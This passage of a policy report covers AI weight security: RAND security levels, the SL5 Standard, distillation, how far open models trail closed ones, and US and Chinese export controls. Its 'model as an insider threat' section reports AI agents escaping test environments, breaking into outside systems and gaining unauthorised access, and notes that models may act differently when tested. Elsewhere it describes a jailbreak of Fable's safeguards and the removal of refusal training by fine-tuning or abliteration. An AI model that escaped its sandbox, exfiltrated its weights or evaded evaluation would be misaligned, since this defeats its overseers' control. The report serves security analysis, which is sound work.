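Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the model's answers on a separate, isolated server. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a known starting value called a seed. The isolated server uses the same seed to work out which token the model should have chosen. Rounding differences between chips still let a thief hide a little information in the answers. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, the check reduced the hidden information to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. At that rate, stealing the 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

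The largest model in these tests was far smaller than a frontier model, and the check covers only theft through the model's answers. But the check could make a limit on outgoing data workable for companies with many customers. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both sides may have been right about different systems, since a limit that hardly affects an in-house research model would shut down a public service.

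How long a theft needs to take depends on why the developer is protecting the model. If open models really are three to six months behind the best closed ones, a thief who took 185 days to copy the file might find that a free model was just as good by the time the copy was complete. That delay is enough to protect a commercial lead. If the developer is guarding an ability that it hopes nobody will publish, such as help with making a biological weapon, the file stays dangerous for years and the limit has to be much lower.

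### The SL5 Standard

In its 2024 study, RAND concluded that no organisation could yet achieve SL5. The first detailed plan for achieving it is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. It is the work of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

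The standard has 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, staff, suppliers and buildings. Each control adds to or tightens one in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general security catalogue. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion, and techniques years ahead of public knowledge.

The central idea is an isolated network containing even more isolated areas called weight enclaves. Only the enclaves hold the weights of the most dangerous models. Each enclave is in a single building, runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, and has a hardware limit on outgoing data. Researchers work in the outer part of the network, where AI models can also write and run experiments. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted disks.

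The network has no internet connection, so a model inside it cannot serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, which they expect to earn more from using its best model in-house than from selling access. A company that wanted to sell access to the same model would have to put a copy somewhere less secure.

The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold classified information. They have unbroken walls, interlocking doors, shielding against stray radio signals and no windows unless safety codes require them. Staff cannot bring in wireless devices. At least two people with the highest of five clearance levels must always be present, and everyone else needs an escort.

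The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding that they need it. This will work only if the measures that take longest are already in place. Shielding a data centre is much easier during construction than afterwards. Chip designers settle security features years before a chip goes on sale, so a developer that wants better protection in its 2029 chips has to ask for it before the design is fixed. Recruiting, vetting and monitoring trusted staff requires an organisation that most companies do not have. The 43 controls concentrate on these long preparations and leave out many other measures that SL5 would require.

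The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether any long-distance link between sites can be secure against a leading state, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers. There is also no reliable way to detect outside data designed to corrupt a model during training.

### Research speed and the strongest attackers

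Strict security slows research. Researchers cannot write and test code interactively inside a weight enclave, as they normally would, but must submit it and wait for it to be tested and signed. Training across several sites becomes nearly impossible, because a single exchange of parameter updates for a model with 2 trillion parameters would take 185 days over a line limited to 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites might instead exchange disks once a day during reinforcement learning.

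Even much smaller improvements take a lot of staff time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April, after the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

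A developer that alone bears the cost of securing its weights may fall behind its rivals. The company that spends least on security could then take the lead, and its weights would be the easiest to steal. Requiring the same security of every developer would remove much of this disadvantage, at least among companies under the same law.

RAND's experts disagreed most about whether any of these measures could stop a leading state. Their views ranged from the belief that the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker to the claim that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

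Past breaches support the pessimists. Attackers have breached American intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme, which had strong reasons to protect their secrets and powers that no company has. RAND also judged in 2024 that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. But RAND deliberately left measures that would need novel research out of its study, so it considers the obstacles to SL5 to be mainly engineering, money and time.

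No test can settle this dispute, because the best attackers keep their methods secret. National security experts told RAND that the public never learns of most attacks by the strongest states. A company that has never detected such an attack may be secure or may have missed one.

A defence can be useful even if a leading state could eventually beat it. A state six months behind has little reason to spend years and $1 billion stealing a model when it can train its own, but a state that cannot get enough chips to train one has much more reason. RAND expects that companies will probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5, while the Task Force says only that government involvement may prove necessary. Nevo has proposed a national programme to reach SL5.

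### What developers say about their own security

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company put the ASL-3 standard from its safety policy into effect in May 2025. Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released under the standard. ASL-3 is a level on the company's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. Its security measures mainly target non-state attackers and include limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights. Also in May 2025, according to the policy's published history, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers that ASL-3 has to stop. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats, so ASL-3 appears close to SL3 against outsiders and somewhat below it against insiders.

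The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 promises to keep or improve these protections. It also recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unless its competitors do too. It does promise to research defences against the best-resourced attackers, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that two such projects had begun by April 2026.

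By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and its computing clusters blocked all outgoing traffic by default. These steps match RAND's advice, but they do not show that the company has reached SL4, which also requires isolated storage and four independent layers of defence.

Someone can misuse a model without stealing its weights, as happened in an incident the same year. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get unauthorised access to several models. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the access only through a tip from outside the company, and ended it within 90 minutes of finding out.

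Other developers' commitments vary widely. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that some had promised to secure their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that will adopt measures based on RAND's advice "if and when" its models prove proficient in certain dangerous areas. The evaluation gave that developer's framework no credit for measurable security thresholds because it contained none. A developer that waits for such evidence may also need years to complete some measures, such as securing its buildings and hardware suppliers.

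Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. The two earlier cases RAND cited, involving models from Meta and Mistral, were leaks. This is only mildly reassuring, since a competent thief would try to keep the theft secret and a victim might not want to announce it. Outsiders also have little information for estimating a company's security. Anthropic removes details of its protections from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but makes its progress harder to judge.

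### The model as an insider threat

Developers increasingly give AI models the access of a trusted employee, letting them write code, run experiments and operate company computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI controlled and then broke into Hugging Face. Their escape is evidence that a model can itself be an insider threat. Anthropic now lists its own models "hacking out" of its systems as a risk alongside the theft of weights. The EU's Code of Practice also asks developers to guard against models copying themselves, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

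Many defences work equally well against people and models. Limiting outgoing data to 1 megabit per second slows a model that tries to send out its own weights exactly as much as it slows a spy. Isolated enclaves also help, as does requiring two approvals, provided neither comes from a copy of the same model.

Vetting is harder to apply to AI models than to employees. A company can check an employee's past and interview people who know them, but it has to judge a model mainly from tests, and the model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. A single model can also work as thousands of agents at once, far more than people can watch, so developers use other AI systems to monitor them. The SL5 Standard includes misaligned models among its threats but has no measures specifically for them yet.

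Anthropic reported three incidents in July 2026 in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic has since introduced software that watches for escape attempts, blocks them and alerts a person. To find weaknesses first, it also has models try to break out of test environments under supervision.

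thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is not convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out. Anthropic's argument depends partly on noticing the attempt, but thezvi points out that its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs before a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure brought this to light. Those runs happened outside Anthropic's own systems, where moving terabytes of weights would be much harder. Still, they are a good reason to prefer a fixed hardware limit to a defence that works only if someone is paying attention.

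### Why know-how is harder to contain

A thief who learns how a developer made its weights may not need to steal them. RAND's second study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), is about protecting the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to train. It identifies 44 ways to obtain such knowledge, again in nine categories, and defines five insight security levels for the same five classes of attacker.

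Model weights can be contained because they are large, but know-how takes up too little space to be contained the same way. A 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would cross a 1-megabit-per-second line in less than a tenth of a second. Some ideas fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and a visitor might pick one up from a screen. They are also in too many places to lock away, including documents, messages, laptops and researchers' memories.

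Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of improvements would need only about a third as many chips for the same result. The theft would therefore make a limit on chips less effective and reduce the developer's lead.

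The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people or computers have all of it. The first two insight levels are mostly good ordinary practice, such as giving people only the information they need. The third adds formal classification of information, separate networks and a programme against insider threats. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI companies could probably start on all three now.

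The top two levels could require researchers to work in isolated buildings, undergo government-style vetting, and accept restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. Companies that protect only weights can spare most of their staff these restrictions, because the weights can stay on a few servers. Protecting ideas affects everyone who knows them and may slow research, since researchers often make progress by discussing unfinished work with colleagues.

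A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how because it considers the weights a likelier target. That could be reasonable against a terrorist group, which could use a stolen model but could not train one. It would be riskier against a state with plenty of chips, which might need only the method to train its own. The study's experts considered human sources a highly feasible route for every class of attacker, including amateurs, partly because employees can accidentally reveal an idea at a conference or over dinner.

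## How capabilities spread without theft

Even if a developer guards its weights and know-how well, many other people may have much the same capabilities a few months later. Another company may publish the weights of a comparable model, which it may have trained partly by distillation, using answers from the first developer's model. A company that the developer would rather not serve may also buy access through a subsidiary in a country where the developer does business.

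### Why nobody can recall a published model

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. At first, customers could use the model only through Moonshot's own apps and programming interface (API), so the company could monitor how people used it, block accounts or withdraw it. By 5 November the weights were on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot had no such control over copies running elsewhere, and Hugging Face could delete its own copy but not those people had already made.

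Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, user bans and classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) depend on controlling access to the model. Once the weights are published, the main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can train it to comply again. Gomes cites earlier work by the institute in which this took a few dozen examples and a few minutes. Another method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it.

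A developer can still decide what to teach a model before releasing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent. Kimi K3, released in July, had solved 33.3 per cent. The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 and left the rest in the published weights. Someone with suitable data and chips could try to train the missing skills back in.

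### How far open models trail closed ones

Evaluators measure the lag by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a given open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. The result depends heavily on which tests they use.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. It ran nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed itself to these benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public. To combine the results, CAISI adapted a method from the marking of exams, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

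chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so if DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 per cent of the time. The closest match to DeepSeek's model was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

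DeepSeek's own results put its model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. The model came within six percentage points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics and natural science benchmark, but on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the questions may end up in its training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones.

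The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same statistical method and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Its hacking ability was closer to the frontier, at the level of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. UK AISI also found it level with Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks of its own. But in a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. UK AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such simulations.

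Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and it has a separate index for hacking. Barry used the hacking index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to place GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including two non-public benchmarks | About 8 months |
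| DeepSeek's own results | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks; simulated network attacks | 4 months; almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models from January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

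Nobody has published a comparable figure, measured in months, for Kimi K3. The British and American institutes tested only its hacking skills, in a joint preliminary assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run an attacker's code on the target, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, but a few months earlier no open-weight model could complete the attack.

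Moonshot's figures for K3.1 Pro again differ from outside ones. Moonshot says the model is less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that it scores 47 on the broader index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model.

The evaluators also disagree about the trend. UK AISI's tests show a narrowing gap in hacking, where the lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag on its general index rose from three months to four. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to grow to as much as nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and to distillation. Some of the disagreement comes from timing, because the gap is smallest on the day a strong open model comes out. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks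 of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September.

A reasonable working estimate is that open models trail the best closed models by four to eight months. The software organisation Mozilla put the lag at three to six months in September, according to Tom's Hardware. The four-to-eight-month estimate understates the lead of a developer that uses a model in-house before releasing it. It may also not hold for the largest advances. UK AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If Barry's estimate of the lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, that model had only caught up with the best closed models of January or February, before the jump.

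### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to imitate the answers. The student can learn whatever the answers show, such as how to plan a long task or when to check a calculation. It learns much more if the teacher displays its reasoning, because each answer then contains a worked solution.

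The student does not receive the teacher's weights, architecture or training data. It learns mostly about the kinds of prompts its developer thought to send, and it needs a good base model to start from. An API customer usually gets only the words the teacher produces, whereas DistilBERT was trained on the probability its teacher gave to every possible word when filling in hidden words in a text.

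In the summer of 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Anthropic's letter to the Senate Banking Committee alleged about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. That averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might make in a few months, so the volume on any one account might not have looked suspicious.

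If the average exchange was 1,000 tokens long, the collection came to 29 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4 on 33 trillion, more than a thousand times as many. Distillation on this scale cannot replace pre-training, but it can supply excellent material for post-training, and it needs little compute. Training a model with 49 billion active parameters on 29 billion tokens takes 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass. The 757 H100s that a Chinese company can use at one foreign data centre under the new American rule could do this in about eight hours. Chip controls therefore limit a developer's ability to build the base model but barely affect its ability to train that model on distilled data.

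### The accusations and the evidence

The American government had taken up the issue before Anthropic's letter. A White House memorandum in April 2026 called distillation of American models a national security concern. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, some people speculated that the company had used American companies' intellectual property to train it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced an investigation into Chinese intellectual-property theft and raised the possibility of sanctions. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times.

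Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation, and the public evidence cannot settle the matter. Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and it competes with the company it accuses. Even if the figures are exact, they measure how much material someone collected, not how much it improved Alibaba's models. The security agencies may have other sources, but outsiders cannot check them. The estimate that distillation closes about half of China's 13-month gap in compute is inferred from the models' performance.

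American developers have made distillation harder. OpenAI suspended API customers linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning from users. Tom's Hardware cites a report that hiding the reasoning is causing trouble for DeepSeek. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to limits on distillation, because the rule on renting chips abroad took effect in November and Z.ai has reportedly already delayed releases for lack of chips.

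### Access through a subsidiary

A Chinese company can get American AI services without fraudulent accounts if a developer is willing to sell to its foreign subsidiary. According to the Atlantic Council, the Financial Times reported in the summer of 2026 that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had units in Singapore that were customers of OpenAI and Google. The Pentagon has put all three parents on its 1260H list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. The list restricts what the Defense Department can buy, but does not forbid selling to these companies.

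American export law requires a licence to ship H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. But the Atlantic Council points out that no equivalent restriction applies when such subsidiaries buy AI services, so Google can lawfully sell the same subsidiary access to a model that runs on much better chips.

The developers therefore set their own rules on who may use their services. Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong and relies on terms of use that ban distillation. OpenAI excludes China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its protections. Anthropic also restricts access in China and Hong Kong, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. It has reportedly also acted against distillation through subsidiaries in Singapore. As a result,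 one developer may refuse a Tencent unit in Singapore that another accepts as a customer.

A company that buys access to a model gets much less than one that has the weights, because the developer can read its requests, limit their number and close the account. A subsidiary that runs a shopping assistant for Singaporean customers poses little danger unless it passes its access to its parent company or collects the model's answers for distillation. A contract that forbids this helps only if the developer can detect violations.

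The Atlantic Council compares the problem to the spyware trade. QuaDream, an Israeli spyware vendor, set up a subsidiary outside Israel to get around Israeli export controls and reach European customers. The Council recommends that resellers and business customers disclose their ultimate owners, and that governments track company officers as well as company names. Disclosure would work well for the Singapore units, whose owners are already known, but less well for 25,000 accounts opened under false identities.

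### The dispute over restricting open weights

Gomes argues that limits on open-weight models can reduce safety if governments offer nothing in their place. Many countries have too few chips to train a large model, and open weights let them run one without sending their data abroad. Without open weights, Gomes expects users to turn to unapproved tools, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western regulation, where oversight is weakest. The evidence includes chip smuggling and a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools.

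Neither example involves a restriction on publishing weights. Employees can evade a chatbot ban because the chatbot is still available, which would not be true of a model that nobody publishes. Gomes's doubt that one country can do much alone is better supported. If the United States had banned American open-weight models in 2026, customers of American developers could have switched to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. A restriction in China, which has drafted a rule on exporting weights, would affect the strongest open models directly.

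Gomes also argues that restrictions don't address the real weakness, which is that anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove its safeguards. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, could do this to a closed model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. This is a good reason to supervise such services but a weak argument for publishing weights, because OpenAI can screen the examples its customers upload, while nobody can monitor what people do with downloaded weights. Gomes would build the safeguards into chips, which would attest to what they run and limit unapproved work. Such hardware is still years away, and most of today's chips would lack it.

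Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The disagreement depends on how quickly ordinary organisations can adopt new defences, and Papadatos has the better case on that point. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models for hacking risk reportedly excludes open-weight models.

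Some forms of control remain possible after publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". The obvious candidates are the companies that host models and rent out chips, because large models need expensive equipment that most users will rent. A government could require these companies to identify their users, watch for misuse and refuse to host versions without safeguards.

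Such rules would work better on large commercial users than on small criminal ones. UK AISI estimates that an attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and bills that small would not stand out at any cloud company. A group that owns two servers needs no provider, a host in another country may face no such rule, and smaller open models already run on home computers. Provider controls would work best against operations that need thousands of copies of a model at once, such as a fraud scheme that talks to many victims.

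### What guarding closed weights still buys

If a thief copies a new model on the day its developer finishes it, other people could have its abilities within hours. If the weights stay secure, other people will probably have to wait four to eight months for an open model of similar strength, or longer if the developer delays its own release. UK AISI calls this interval preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use this time to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally capable tools without safeguards.

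The value of a six-month delay depends on the danger. A software company can fix a serious flaw in days or weeks, so six months is useful, although many customers will install the fix late. Six months is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen. For biological weapons, weight security helps only while every capable developer also refrains from publishing its weights, because one open release would undo the protection.

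Protecting weights brings the largest benefit for models that a developer keeps in-house, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, and rivals learn little about what to imitate. The strictest protections, such as the isolated networks of the SL5 Standard, therefore make most sense for unreleased models. Once an open model matches an older closed one, the developer could spend less on guarding the older weights. It should first compare the dangerous abilities separately, since an open model can match a closed one overall and still be much worse at writing exploits.

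Secure weights also preserve a lead that a country could use to slow AI development. Dario Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because otherwise the Chinese projects would overtake them. By that reasoning, a lead of four to eight months permits a pause of about the same length, and a successful theft could remove most of that lead overnight. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that a larger lead would make anyone more willing to pause. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer.

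## Export controls on models in the United States and China

American developers have generally been free to sell online access to their models to foreigners, including the subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In June 2026 the US government ended this freedom for two Anthropic models by requiring a licence before any foreigner could use them. In October China proposed requiring licences to export the weights of the largest Chinese models, but the proposal did not cover online use.

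### Three ways a model can go abroad

A developer can send the weights to a foreign customer, who then has a copy. The developer can also put the weights on a server in another country and run the model there itself. Or it can keep the weights at home and let foreigners use the model over the internet, so that only prompts and responses cross the border.

Sending the weights abroad fits export law easily, because a file that leaves the country is much like a blueprint that does. Hosting them on foreign servers also moves the file across a border, even if nobody outside the company receives it. Online access is harder to fit. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that governments designed export controls for transfers of goods, software and technical information, but customers worldwide use the leading American models while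 the weights stay in the United States.

American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export" to that person's country, even if the release happens inside an office in San Francisco. A control on a model can therefore apply when a developer shares it with its own foreign engineers.

Requiring a licence only to export the weights file keeps foreigners from getting copies, but they can still use the model online and distil it. Requiring a licence for online access as well can prevent this, but it affects every foreign customer, and most of them are harmless.

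### Classification 4E091

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule introduced the first American export control on models. It created classification 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations but not weights that a developer had published. National Law Review explains that exporting controlled weights to any country required a licence, and that BIS would apply a presumption of denial outside a short list of allies.

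The classification also covered some models that no American had worked on. Under a new foreign direct product rule, weights trained anywhere became subject to American export law if the data centre was built around American AI chips. If a Malaysian company had trained such a model in Johor on Nvidia chips, it would have needed permission from the US government to send the weights to Brazil.

Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but BIS never enforced the rule. The text of 4E091 stayed in the regulations after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, though many accounts date the end of 4E091 to that month. National Law Review warned in July 2026 that BIS could revive it without notice or consultation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for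 Congress, had concluded in May that the decision not to enforce was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress.

According to WilmerHale, the remote-access rule of November 2026 rescinded the whole framework, so 4E091 was presumably rescinded too. A narrower control on weights, dating from January 2026, requires cloud companies that receive H200-class chips under the case-by-case licences for China to promise not to transfer model weights trained on those chips.

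### The June 2026 letters

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government up to 30 days to review advanced models before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. Anthropic gave officials a preview of its new model. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that blocked hacking tasks. Mythos 5, essentially the same model without some of those safeguards, was available only to selected users.

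Within days, an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq (2026), the method reportedly gave users access to the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. BIS uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, and they take effect without publication. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the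 restriction was necessary.

The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to another analysis on Mondaq (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. It called the order disproportionate because models already on the market had the same weakness, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It did not go to court. Its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the company changed its privacy policy so it could collect users' citizenship and nationality.

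On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers had lost access to.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 returned with additional safeguards the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions in mid-July, so ending the licence requirement did not by itself make it available abroad.

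No comparable letter to OpenAI is publicly known, but on 26 June the company announced that it would release its next models first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. It described this as a short-term step that the government had requested. According to National Law Review, OpenAI also reportedly agreed to give officials the right to approve some customers. OpenAI had good reason to agree to a voluntary request, because a competitor had just lost its best product in 90 minutes.

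### The legal grounds and the objections

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

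Mayer Brown's lawyers see three weaknesses in this argument. First, export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was needed. Second, the military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the licence requirement applied worldwide. Third, the lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but they know of no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement because of that concern.

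The third objection is that offering access to a model is not an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote, and the cloud industry had relied on them. Fable 5's customers received the model's answers but not its weights. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had the power to control remote access.

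However, an answer can contain controlled technology. If a model explains how to build a missile guidance system, the person reading the explanation has received that technology, even if the weights were never exported. This would justify controlling particular answers, and perhaps a model that gives them readily, but it is a poor basis for a licence requirement that also covers ordinary uses, such as help with a tax return.

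Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded Commerce's powers. A court may never need to decide the case, because Commerce lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them. Mayer Brown suggests that if BIS wants to use this power again, it should define the capabilities that concern it and publish a temporary control under classification 0Y521, a holding category for new technologies. Other developers would then know in advance which models the control covers.

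### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. In the 1990s, export controls that required a licence to publish encryption software online faced legal challenges on these grounds. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional, largely because officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadlines. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before any rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code was protected, but that judges could consider what the code does when it runs.

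Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Programmers read each other's code to learn how a method works, but weights are set by a training algorithm, and hardly anyone can learn much by reading them. A developer could reply that publishing weights communicates something even if nobody reads the numbers, because it lets other researchers study and modify the model. That argument is most persuasive for open-weight models, and 4E091 avoided it because it did not control published weights.

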